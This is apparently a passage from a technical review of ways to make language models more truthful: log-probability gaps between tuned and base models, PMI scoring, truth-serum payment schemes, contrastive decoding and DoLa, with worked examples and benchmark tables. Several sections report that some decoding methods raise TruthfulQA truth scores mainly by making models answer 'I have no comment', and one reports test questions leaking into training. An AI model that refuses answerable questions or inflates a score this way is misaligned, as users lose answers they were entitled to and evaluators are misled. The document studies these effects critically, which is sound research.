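Some recent training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models have to move a long way anyway. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also omits it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer snapshot of the model being trained, so the penalty no longer measures distance from the base. If training without a penalty ran to its end, one answer would take all the probability and the gap would not show how the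 other answers compared. In practice, training stops well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen distance from the starting model.

In a looser sense, the derivation applies to every tuned model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any tuned model is the ideal solution for some reward, namely $\beta$ times its own gap. But with this reward, the claim that the gap ranks answers by reward is true by definition. This reward reflects whatever training did to the model, including side effects, and may differ from what the judges wanted.

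### When the ratio picks a rare answer

Suppose the two models give these invented probabilities when someone asks which fruit Adam and Eve ate:

| Answer | Base model | Tuned model | Difference | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Not specified | 0.19 | 0.36 | +0.17 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Fig | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 | 4 | 1.39 |

The tuned model's answer is "apple". Subtracting the base model's probability from the tuned model's picks the correct answer, "not specified". The gap picks "fig" because its probability quadrupled, even though the tuned model gives it only 4%.

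Under the derivation, with $\beta = 1$ and the reward for "apple" set to zero, the rewards that would produce these numbers are 0.93 for "not specified" and 1.67 for "fig", so "fig" would have the highest reward. But a real model could produce the same numbers even if the reward didn't favor "fig". Tuning may have made the model slightly more likely to give unusual answers, and a rise of three percentage points quadruples a probability of 1%.

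The result also depends on the base model's probability for "fig", which is hard to estimate accurately. If it had been 0.025 instead of 0.01, the ratio would have been 1.6 and "not specified" would have won. The same 0.015 change in the base model's probability for "apple" would hardly affect the ratio for "apple".

### When both models are already right

With only two answers, the difference and the ratio always pick the same one, because any probability one answer gains is lost by the other. That answer can still be wrong. Suppose the question is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. The base model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and the tuned model gives it 0.85, so Sydney rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The gap in log probability is −0.06 for Canberra and 0.41 for Sydney. The rule therefore picks Sydney, although both models gave Canberra a much higher probability.

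If Prelec and colleagues' ideal voters forecast 90% support for an answer and it received 85%, that would be good evidence for the minority answer. The same five-point drop from a base model to a tuned model may reflect only a tendency to hedge.

With three or more answers, the rule can select an error over the correct answer even when tuning makes the correct answer more probable. If the correct answer rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while a rare error rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the rule selects the error, because its probability doubled while the correct answer's grew by a factor of only 1.06. An answer that starts at 0.90 can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, while one that starts at 0.01 can grow a hundredfold. The gap therefore puts any initially popular answer at a disadvantage, whether or not it is true. A user could keep the tuned model's answer whenever its probability is high and consult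 the gap only in close cases, but would need questions with known answers to decide what counts as close.

### Prompting the two models

A tuned model takes input in a chat format, with special tokens marking each speaker's turn, while a base model continues a document, so researchers often prompt them differently. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues ended the prompt with "the correct answer is:" for base models and asked tuned models what the correct answer was. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another common practice, showing a model worked examples, typically three to eight, before the question.

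These choices change what the base model predicts, as the different opening passages did for GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. If the prompt is a list of accurate answers, the base model predicts how an accurate list continues rather than what most people say. The base model's prompt should probably resemble ordinary conversation or a web forum, even if that makes the model look less knowledgeable.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) shows that comparisons across prompts can be hard to interpret. It examines the probabilities that Google's Gemma models assign to one-word answers about the best and worst things in the world. It uses a conversation to prompt the tuned models and a minimal prompt for the base models. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked near the top for the base models but not for the tuned ones. Tuning may have caused this difference, but the change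 of prompt may have too. Words such as "The" and "A" also ranked high on many of the lists, presumably because they begin longer answers.

Giving both models the same plain prompt removes that ambiguity but may also remove much of the effect of tuning. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that chat training acts largely through the tokens that mark the turns. One solution is to score the tuned model under both the plain prompt and the chat prompt. The difference between its two scores shows the effect of the prompt, and the difference between the two models under the plain prompt shows the effect of tuning.

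The gap between a base model and a tuned model also depends on how they are asked to answer. Bondielli and colleagues tested 95 models on almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions, including 714 from TruthfulQA. In one test, they turned each option into a statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. Base and tuned models did about equally well. In another, they showed the models the question and options and asked for an answer. Accuracy on this second test rose much faster with model size, and it overtook accuracy on the statement test at smaller sizes for tuned models than for base models. A gap computed from statements alone may therefore miss most of what tuning does for question answering.

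Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly improves how a model turns its existing preferences into an answer. Laubrock found a clear case of this with statements containing a negation. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models didn't use this information in their answers, but their tuned versions did. When the task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the information was again available inside the models, but tuned models used it less well on average than base models.

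### Grouping answers and handling length

The earlier example treated "not specified" as a single answer, although different wordings share its probability. Suppose the base model gives "The Bible doesn't say" 0.10 and "Genesis names no fruit" 0.09, and the tuned model gives them 0.35 and 0.01. The first wording has become 3.5 times as probable and the second nine times less probable. The user should add up the probabilities of all the wordings under each model before taking logarithms:

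$$\text{gap}(\text{group}) = \log \sum_{a \in \text{group}} p_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid q) - \log \sum_{a \in \text{group}} p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$$

This gives a ratio of 0.36 to 0.19, as before. Averaging the two separate gaps would give −0.47 and suggest that tuning had made the answer less likely.

Razin and colleagues found that this is a general weakness of implicit rewards. In their analysis, training that raises the implicit reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. When they reworded or translated the answers in a test set, separate reward models usually performed better than implicit rewards.

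To find the wordings, a user can generate many answers from each model and group them by meaning. But counting how often each group appears is a poor way to estimate its probability, because tuned models repeat themselves. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, 16 answers from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with 1.8 for the final models. An answer missing from the tuned model's sample would get a share of zero and a gap of minus infinity. Calculating the probability of each wording directly from both models is safer.

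Length is also a problem. Subtracting the base model's log probability removes some of the bias against long answers, but an answer's gap is still the sum of its tokens' gaps, so small differences accumulate. Twenty tokens with a gap of 0.1 each add up to 2, which ranks above a one-token answer with a gap of 0.5. Averaging over tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does with ordinary log probabilities, reverses the order. The derivation supports the sum, because the reward is given for the whole answer. Averaging may still be sensible if the small differences come from a general change of style, but the score then no longer ranks answers by reward.

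The user also has to decide where an answer ends. The probability of the words "an apple" includes every reply that begins with them, even one that goes on to say that Genesis never names the fruit. Including the token that ends the reply avoids this, but it lowers the answer's probability under a tuned model that often adds an explanation. Asking both models for a short answer, or for the letter of an option, reduces the problem.

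### Setting a probability floor

The "fig" problem becomes severe when a user scores every possible answer instead of a short list. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that pairs of models assign to every token in their shared vocabulary. The largest log ratios often belonged to junk tokens that neither model would give as an answer. A simple remedy is to ignore answers below a minimum probability, as some decoding methods do. A minimum of 0.05 under the tuned model would exclude "fig" and leave "not specified" as the winner, but a minimum of 0.03 would not exclude "fig".

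Christian and colleagues avoid a sharp cut-off by weighting the gap by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{tuned}} + p_{\text{base}}\right)\left(\log p_{\text{tuned}} - \log p_{\text{base}}\right)$$

To test this score, they trained a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority, then checked which measures could identify those words. The weighted score did best. In the fruit example, it gives −0.20 for "apple", 0.18 for "not specified" and 0.03 for "fig". These values are almost the same as those from subtracting the probabilities.

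With either remedy, the rule can no longer find a correct answer that the tuned model hardly ever produces. In Razin and colleagues' route puzzle, a floor would have excluded every correct route. A floor is safer if the candidates include junk or the models' small probabilities are unreliable. The plain ratio makes more sense for a short list of serious answers and a model whose training rewarded correctness.

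## Are "surprisingly likely" answers from a single base model more often true?

Goel tested a related idea that needs only one base model. The method computes the probability of each candidate answer twice, once after the question and once after a bare question mark, and picks the answer with the highest ratio between the two:

$$\text{score}(a \mid q) = \log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q) - \log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid \text{"?"})$$

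Goel calls the second probability the prior. It measures how common the answer is as a reply to questions in general. An answer is "surprisingly likely" when the question makes it much more probable than its prior.

Testing Goel's score doesn't test the tuned-minus-base gap, because the score uses no tuned model and adds $\log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$, which the gap subtracts. The two scores also correct for different kinds of popularity. Goel's corrects for how common an answer is in general, while the gap corrects for how common it is as a reply to the specific question. In Goel's example, the question is which Dutch city is home to the government. Amsterdam is a likelier reply than The Hague to most questions about Dutch cities, so dividing by a general prior helps The Hague. But "apple" is a common reply to the question about Adam and Eve in particular, and a prior based on a bare question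 mark doesn't capture that misconception. If Goel's ratio works, it shows that a log ratio can beat plain probability, but not that tuning moves a model towards the truth.

### The peer truth serum

Besides the Bayesian truth serum, Goel draws on a payment scheme that doesn't ask people for forecasts. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, consider a centre that collects reports it can't check, such as product reviews, and publishes the share $R(x)$ of earlier reports that gave each answer $x$. In the simplest version, a person who reports $x$ earns $1/R(x)$ if another randomly chosen person also reports $x$, and nothing otherwise. Agreement on a rare answer therefore pays more. Someone who has observed $o$ and reports $x$ can expect to earn

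$$\frac{P(x \mid o)}{R(x)}$$

Suppose 90% of earlier reviewers liked a product, and a new customer receives a faulty one. The customer now thinks that 25% of buyers are dissatisfied, up from 10%. Reporting "satisfied" would earn 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83, on average, while reporting "dissatisfied" would earn 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. The honest report earns more even though the customer still expects most buyers to be satisfied. If the centre paid the same amount for any agreement, the customer would earn more by falsely reporting "satisfied".

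The scheme works if a person's own observation raises the probability of the matching answer by a larger factor than that of any other answer. Faltings and colleagues call this the self-predicting condition. Goel's version uses the same formula, but replaces the observation with the question and the published share with the answer's probability after a question mark. The reason for trusting the formula then no longer applies, because a customer's experience is evidence about the product, while a question only sets the topic and usually provides no evidence about which answer is true.

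### Pointwise mutual information and competing wordings

Researchers in language processing already used the same log ratio under the name pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is symmetric, by Bayes' rule:

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \log \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)}$$

Since $P(q)$ is the same for every answer, picking the highest PMI means picking the answer that makes the question most probable.

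Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, used PMI to deal with different wordings of one answer, which compete for a limited amount of probability. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed, and "puddle" can have a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "puddle" has a probability of 0.4% after the question and 0.04% after a general prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.1% and 0.001%. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "whirlpool bath" ranks higher by PMI because the ratio of its two probabilities is 100, compared with 10 for "puddle".

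Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates of $P(a)$ with no context varied wildly, so they measured the prior after a short phrase that suited the task, such as "the answer is:". For every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, this version of PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on more of the 16 multiple-choice question sets than any other method they tried.

It is less clear whether competition between wordings explains the improvement. To remove the competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about cause and effect. For a question about why a bar closed, they scored "the bar closed" after each possible reason, "it was 3am" and "it was crowded", instead of scoring the reasons themselves. The accuracy of plain probability then rose from 69% to 73% for the largest GPT-2, close to the 72% that PMI achieved on the original questions. For the largest GPT-3, however, it fell from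 85% to 84%, while PMI had reached 89%. The reversed sentences may read less naturally, which could hide some of the benefit of removing the competition.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between synonyms can change which answer ranks highest. If "whirlpool bath" has 55% of the probability and "puddle" has 35%, the remaining 10% can't change the order, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "puddle". They also noticed that an answer that suits many questions has a high prior, so its PMI is low even when it is correct.

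### Results on TruthfulQA

Goel scored TruthfulQA's reference answers with four sizes of GPT-2 and three of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. Each question has 7.6 answers on average, and choosing any true one counts as correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Base model | Highest probability | Highest average log probability per token | Highest ratio | Top two: lower prior | Top two: higher prior |
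|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 42 | 40 | 51 | 52 | 47 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 38 | 39 | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 37 | 38 | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 36 | 36 | 52 | 47 | 43 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 34 | 54 | 58 | 47 | 40 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 43 | 55 | 59 | 54 | 47 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 37 | 51 | 58 | 50 | 41 |

The ratio beats plain probability on every model, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Goel's abstract correctly gives 24 points as the largest gain, but the text attributes it to the 70B model, which improved by 21 points, instead of the 7B model. Plain probability also becomes less accurate as GPT-2 gets larger, while the ratio does not.

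These gains start from a very low base. About 46% of the reference answers are true, so random choice should score near that, and plain probability does worse on all seven models. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to produce this result, so almost any departure from the most probable answer is likely to help. The last two columns of the table show this effect with two methods that choose between the two most probable answers to the question. One picks the answer with the lower prior, similar to Goel's ratio, and the other picks the one with the higher prior. Even picking the higher prior beats plain probability by 4 to 7 points, so part of the improvement comes from sometimes rejecting the top answer. Picking the lower prior does better still, with a gain of 10 to 13 points, so the prior is also useful.

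Averaging the log probability over an answer's tokens requires no prior and gets most of the ratio's gain on LLaMA-2. It reaches 54% on the 7B model and 51% on the 70B model, while the ratio scores 4 and 7 points higher. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the two methods might behave alike because tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, which makes an answer's length a rough guide to its prior. But this doesn't explain why averaging has almost no effect on GPT-2, where the ratio gains 9 to 16 points.

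Subtracting the prior instead of dividing by it doesn't help either. Accuracy stays within about three points of what ranking by plain probability achieves on every model. The prior of a whole sentence is usually tiny compared with its probability after the question, so subtracting it barely changes the ranking.

For the 7B model, Goel also counted how individual questions changed:

| | Ratio correct | Ratio wrong |
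|---|---|---|
| **Plain probability correct** | 161 | 120 |
| **Plain probability wrong** | 313 | 223 |

Goel uses these counts to show that the ratio does more than reverse the original choices, but they also show that it does little to preserve correct ones. The ratio was right on 57% of the questions that plain probability had answered correctly and 58% of those that plain probability had answered wrongly. If the ratio mainly corrected popular errors, it should have done better on the first group.

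### Where the ratio fails

The ratio improved the 7B model's accuracy in 28 of TruthfulQA's 38 categories and reduced it in seven. For the 13B model, it improved accuracy in 23 categories and reduced it in 13. Some of the changes were very large.

| Category | 7B: plain probability | 7B: ratio | 13B: plain probability | 13B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion between people | 4% | 74% | 9% | 65% |
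| Misconceptions | 33% | 73% | 29% | 70% |
| Misquotations | 50% | 88% | 31% | 88% |
| Logical falsehoods | 86% | 29% | 86% | 29% |
| Misinformation | 75% | 8% | 100% | 17% |
| Questions that depend on the current time | 44% | 6% | 88% | 19% |
| Politics | 60% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

The abstract claims gains of up to 70 points in single categories, which matches the first row. A few gains are slightly larger, including one of 75 points for the largest GPT-2, but many categories have so few questions that these extremes mean little.

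Goel noticed that in many of the categories that got worse, the correct answer is "I have no comment". The phrase can follow almost any question, so a particular question does little to raise its probability, and its ratio stays close to one. A false answer on the right topic easily gets a higher ratio, because the question makes its words more probable. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this problem. The gap might not share it. If tuning has taught a model to decline such questions, "I have no comment" will have become more probable and may have the largest gap.

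The logical falsehoods include tautological questions such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?" The false answer "No, all real numbers are not real numbers" has a low probability after the question, but its prior is presumably far lower because the sentence is so strange, so its ratio is high. This resembles the "fig" problem with the gap, and Goel proposes a similar remedy, requiring a minimum probability after the question. Goel also suggests answering "I have no comment" when no candidate has a high enough probability or ratio.

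### Choosing answers without the question

Goel also tried extending the "lower prior" method from the top two answers to a longer list. The 2023 version of the study reports that accuracy rose to as much as 66%, higher than the ratio method achieved on any model. With a long enough list, the question has no effect on the choice, and the method picks whichever answer is least common as a reply in general. Goel left it out of the main results because it couldn't work as a general way to answer questions.

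Its success suggests that TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in their wording. In the two-option version of the test, Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and that the true answers are slightly longer. Longer answers usually have lower priors, so a method that prefers low priors will tend to pick them. Some of the difference in wording is natural, since "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. But a language model can exploit far more of the wording than a few simple features capture. Namjoo and colleagues report that *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that, after training, scored 83% when shown only the two options, without the question.

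Goel's ratio is also higher for answers with low priors, so some of its gain on TruthfulQA may come from wording alone. How much is uncertain because Goel used the full lists of reference answers, not the two-option version. Namjoo and colleagues released 476 question pairs from which they removed most of the difference in surface features. Repeating Goel's comparison on those pairs would show how much of the gain remains.

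### COPA and StoryCloze

To check whether the ratio also helps on questions that aren't designed to mislead, Goel tried it on two tests of common sense. COPA asks which of two options is the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and StoryCloze asks which of two endings is right for a four-sentence story. On COPA, the ratio changed accuracy by between −1 and +4 points. Goel writes that it never made things worse, but the table shows a fall from 70% to 69% for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. On StoryCloze, the ratio improved every model's accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

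Following Holtzman and colleagues, Goel measured the prior on COPA after "because" or "so", and the GPT-2 results match theirs to the nearest percentage point. COPA and StoryCloze don't involve popular misconceptions, so the gains on StoryCloze suggest that the ratio corrects for something more general, such as how common the wording of an ending is. Replacing the ratio with an average over tokens reduces the 7B LLaMA-2 model's accuracy from 82% to 69% on COPA and from 77% to 68% on StoryCloze.

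The 13B model did unexpectedly badly on both tests. It scored 54% on StoryCloze with plain probability, compared with 77% for the 7B and 70B models. Goel checked the code and repeated the runs without finding the cause, so the 13B results on TruthfulQA also deserve some caution.

### Newer models and later uses

Evidence from newer base models comes mainly from ordinary knowledge tests. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four scoring rules on 15 base models, including Llama 3 70B. PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On ARC, another science test, it was best for ten models on the harder part and none on the easier part. *OLMES* recommends PMI for tests whose correct answers often contain unusual words, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses it on three such tests.

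The choice of scoring rule matters less once a model can use a list of options. Llama 3 70B got 69% on the harder ARC questions when Gu and colleagues scored each answer separately, and 94% when the prompt listed the options and they scored the letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that PMI always helped when the prompt left out the options, but generally reduced accuracy for the two strongest models they tested, both tuned. They advise against using PMI with tuned models.

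Other researchers have used truth serums to train models rather than to choose between finished answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sampled a group of answers to each true-or-false question, along with a forecast of how the group would answer, and used the Bayesian truth serum as the reward. Before training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 23% of the time. Training reduced this to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%, without using the correct answers as labels. The peer truth serum had a similar effect without forecasts, while two schemes that don't give extra reward for rare answers didn't reduce how often the model changed its answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rare answers causes the improvement, though they compared only four schemes on one set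 of questions.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a different form of peer prediction to score answers. Training a model on 50,000 deceptive answers reduced its accuracy. Training it again, using DPO to favour answers with high peer prediction scores, restored most of the lost accuracy.

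## Does contrastive decoding make models more truthful?

Goel's ratio can only rank existing answers, but contrastive decoding uses a similar log ratio to write an answer one token at a time. Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) to make generated text more coherent and less repetitive. On news, Wikipedia and story passages, human raters preferred its continuations for coherence 2.6 times as often as those from a standard sampling method. They didn't measure truthfulness, but other researchers later tested the method and several variants on TruthfulQA.

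### Choosing each token

The usual baseline is greedy decoding, in which a model writes its most probable token every time. Contrastive decoding needs a strong model and a weak one. Li and colleagues paired a version of the open model OPT that has 13 billion parameters with one that has 125 million. Both models read the text so far, and the method then takes three steps:

1. Discard every token whose probability under the strong model is less than a tenth of that model's highest probability.
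2. For each remaining token, subtract the weak model's log probability from the strong model's.
3. Choose the token with the highest score.

In symbols, a token $t$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(t) = \log p_{\text{strong}}(t) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(t) \quad \text{if } p_{\text{strong}}(t) \ge 0.1 \max_w p_{\text{strong}}(w)$$

and otherwise drops out. In practice, Li and colleagues kept the five best partial texts at each step instead of one. They reasoned that large models fail in the same ways as small ones, for instance by repeating themselves, but less often. Subtracting the small model's predictions should therefore weaken these habits and bring out what only the large model has learned.

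In one of their examples, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the strong model gives "1961", a correct next token, a probability of 0.1. The figures for "NetMessage" below are also theirs, but the others are invented.

| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Score | Above the floor of 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.3 | Yes |
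| Washington | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.7 | No |
| NetMessage | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10.6 | No |

Greedy decoding would repeat "Hawaii". Without a floor, the highest-scoring token would be "NetMessage", which makes no sense here. It scores highest because the weak model's probability for it is tens of thousands of times smaller than the strong model's, even though both are close to zero. With the floor, the highest-scoring token is "1961".

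The floor also preserves the correct token when both models give it a high probability. The word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, and after the first, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99. Its score is only 0.0006, so without the floor, many bad continuations would beat it. But every other token has a probability of at most about 0.01, which is far below the floor, so the correct token is the only candidate left.

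If we applied the same floor to whole answers and the tuned-minus-base gap, it would be 0.06 in the fruit example, which is high enough to exclude "fig". It wouldn't help in the Canberra example, because Sydney, at 0.15, is above the floor of 0.085.

### DoLa: subtracting an earlier layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its predictions normally come from only the last one. A researcher can also convert an earlier layer's output into probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) subtracts these early predictions from the final ones, so it needs only one model.

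Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State, a question that most people in the surprisingly popular experiments got wrong. As a LLaMA model processes the text, the probability of "Seattle" stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the later layers. Subtracting an early layer therefore favours "Olympia". This resembles comparing votes with a forecast, but they suggest that the probability of "Seattle" stays steady because it is a grammatically plausible answer, not because it is a popular one.

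At every token, DoLa searches a group of earlier layers for the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, and subtracts that layer's predictions. It keeps the floor of one tenth. Chuang and colleagues used one half of TruthfulQA to choose which group of layers to search on the other half. On four sizes of LLaMA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. For example, LLaMA-33B gave 4 July 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, but with DoLa it gave 2 August.

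### Subtracting a model trained on falsehoods

In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) test induce-then-contrast decoding, in which they train a copy of a model to produce false statements and subtract the copy's predictions from the original's. They report that this brought Llama2-7B-Chat to about the level of ChatGPT on TruthfulQA, and Mistral-7B-Instruct to about the level of GPT-4.

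Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Layers Matter*, repeated the method with false answers that ChatGPT wrote for the HaluEval collection. On MC1, which measures how often the true option ranks first, the Llama model's score rose from 37% to 45% and the Mistral model's from 55% to 63%. A more recent variant, *DHI* (2026), trains the error-prone copy on factual text with a changed training objective, so it doesn't need a collection of falsehoods.

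*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) has a similar aim, but it changes a model's activations, the numbers passed between parts of the network, instead of subtracting predictions. It used labelled answers from TruthfulQA to find places in the network where activations differ between true and false answers. While the model writes, the method shifts those activations in the direction associated with true answers. This raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a lightly tuned LLaMA model. The method found this direction using answers to other questions in the same test, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of questions.

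### True answers that contain no information

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, so a method can raise a model's truth score just by making it refuse more often. Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa and plain contrastive decoding, using LLaMA-7B as the weak model for the latter. Their results, shown in the table as percentages of answers, show how much refusals matter.

| Strong model | Method | True | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
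|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Ordinary decoding | 30.4 | 96.3 | 26.9 | 2.9 |
| | DoLa | 42.1 | 98.3 | 40.8 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | Ordinary decoding | 38.8 | 93.6 | 32.4 | 6.7 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 55.3 | 80.2 | 44.4 | 20.3 |
| | DoLa | 48.8 | 94.9 | 44.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary decoding | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |
| | DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |
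| LLaMA-65B | Ordinary decoding | 50.2 | 84.5 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 75.0 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| | DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 49.2 | 4.8 |

Contrastive decoding raised the truth score by 16 to 25 points, but LLaMA-33B refused to answer 63% of the questions. Chuang and colleagues suspect this happened because the 33B model follows instructions better than the 7B model. The prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply, so subtracting the 7B model's predictions would make that reply more likely.

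Even the apparent gains in the "both" column are doubtful. In the three rows for contrastive decoding, this figure is exactly the product of the two overall percentages. For LLaMA-33B, 81.5% of 45.0% is 36.7%. Multiplying would be correct only if truth and informativeness were unrelated, but a refusal counts as true and uninformative. The figures in the other rows are lower than the products and look like counts of individual answers. In those rows, nearly all uninformative answers were true, so the combined score is close to the true share minus the uninformative share. The same calculation would give contrastive decoding about 36% on the 13B model (three points better than ordinary decoding), 27% on the 33B model (five points worse) and 33% on the 65B model (two points worse).

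DoLa's result on LLaMA-33B is the reverse. The truth score fell by six points, although Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa raises it consistently. The combined score rose, partly because the model attempted far more questions and partly because the share of informative answers that were true rose from 46% to 53%.

*SH2* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern when contrasting two inputs to one model. The method repeats the least predictable words of the question and favours tokens that become more probable when those words are repeated. On LLaMA2-7B, the truth score rose from 49% to 64%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 41% to 42%.

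Plain contrastive decoding also lowered accuracy outside TruthfulQA, on a set of school mathematics problems. In Chuang and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-65B solved 51% of them with ordinary decoding and 44% with contrastive decoding. The 7B model can do some of the reasoning these problems require, so subtracting its predictions may penalise correct steps.

### Sun's study of tuned models

The early gains were mostly in base models or lightly tuned ones, which had plenty of room to improve. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested whether these gains carry over to more thoroughly tuned models. The study covers Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the base version of Llama-3-8B. All five date from 2024, so they are well behind current assistants.

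Sun compared 15 methods of four kinds. Two change how randomly the model samples tokens. Three come from earlier research: contrastive decoding, DoLa and inference-time intervention. Another three add small trained components to the model. The remaining seven prompt the model to reason or revise its answer. They include chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

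Six controls address ways in which an evaluation can produce a false improvement:

- Train the added components on questions that don't appear in the test.
- Have more than one judge model score the same answers.
- Compare each method with simple changes to sampling.
- Check whether answer length or refusals could explain a gain.
- Calculate confidence intervals by resampling the questions.
- Repeat evaluations to see how much the scores vary by chance.

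Sun did not apply all six to every experiment. The main score is the percentage of answers that a judge, Llama-3.3-70B, marks as both true and informative. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, with 95% intervals where Sun reports them. Each method has its own greedy baseline on the same questions.

| Method | Questions | Greedy | With the method | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
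| Slightly random sampling (temperature 0.3) | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 (−1.5 to +3.5) |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven versions | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Inference-time intervention, best of four strengths | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD, a trained component that adjusts logits | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 (−4.9 to +1.1) |
| Chain-of-thought | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
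| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 (+0.5 to +5.6) |

With contrastive decoding, the share of true answers rose from 66% to 93%, while the share of informative answers fell from 69% to 61%. True but uninformative answers rose from 7 to 36, which more than accounts for the 27 extra true answers. Answers that were both true and informative fell from 59 to 57. Informative but false answers also fell, from 10 to 4, so a user who prefers no answer to a wrong one might accept the trade.

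Sun also varied how strongly the method subtracts the second set of predictions. As the weight on the subtraction rose from 0.1 to 2, informativeness fell from 76% to 42%, and the combined score fell from 66% to 40%. Truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% with no clear trend. Sun tested most of these settings on only 50 questions, but the fall in informativeness is large. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious rather than more accurate.

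The two-point loss in the table is too small to show that contrastive decoding does harm. For TRACE-LD, the 95% interval on the first 100 questions ran from −13 to +5 points. Sun also doesn't name the model whose predictions contrastive decoding subtracted. If it was a smaller model, the result is weak evidence about subtracting a tuned model's own base.

DoLa scored one to three points lower than greedy decoding in all seven versions. Sun had to write new implementations of DoLa and inference-time intervention, partly because the official DoLa code doesn't work with Llama-3, so differences in the code could explain some of the failure. However, Chen and colleagues also found almost no change in MC1 score with DoLa on this model.

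TRACE-LD shows the value of keeping test questions out of training. An earlier version gained 7.5 points, but its training data included 27% of the test questions. The version without overlap lost 2 points. The two runs also generated answers differently, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

### Reasoning, self-critique and the choice of judge

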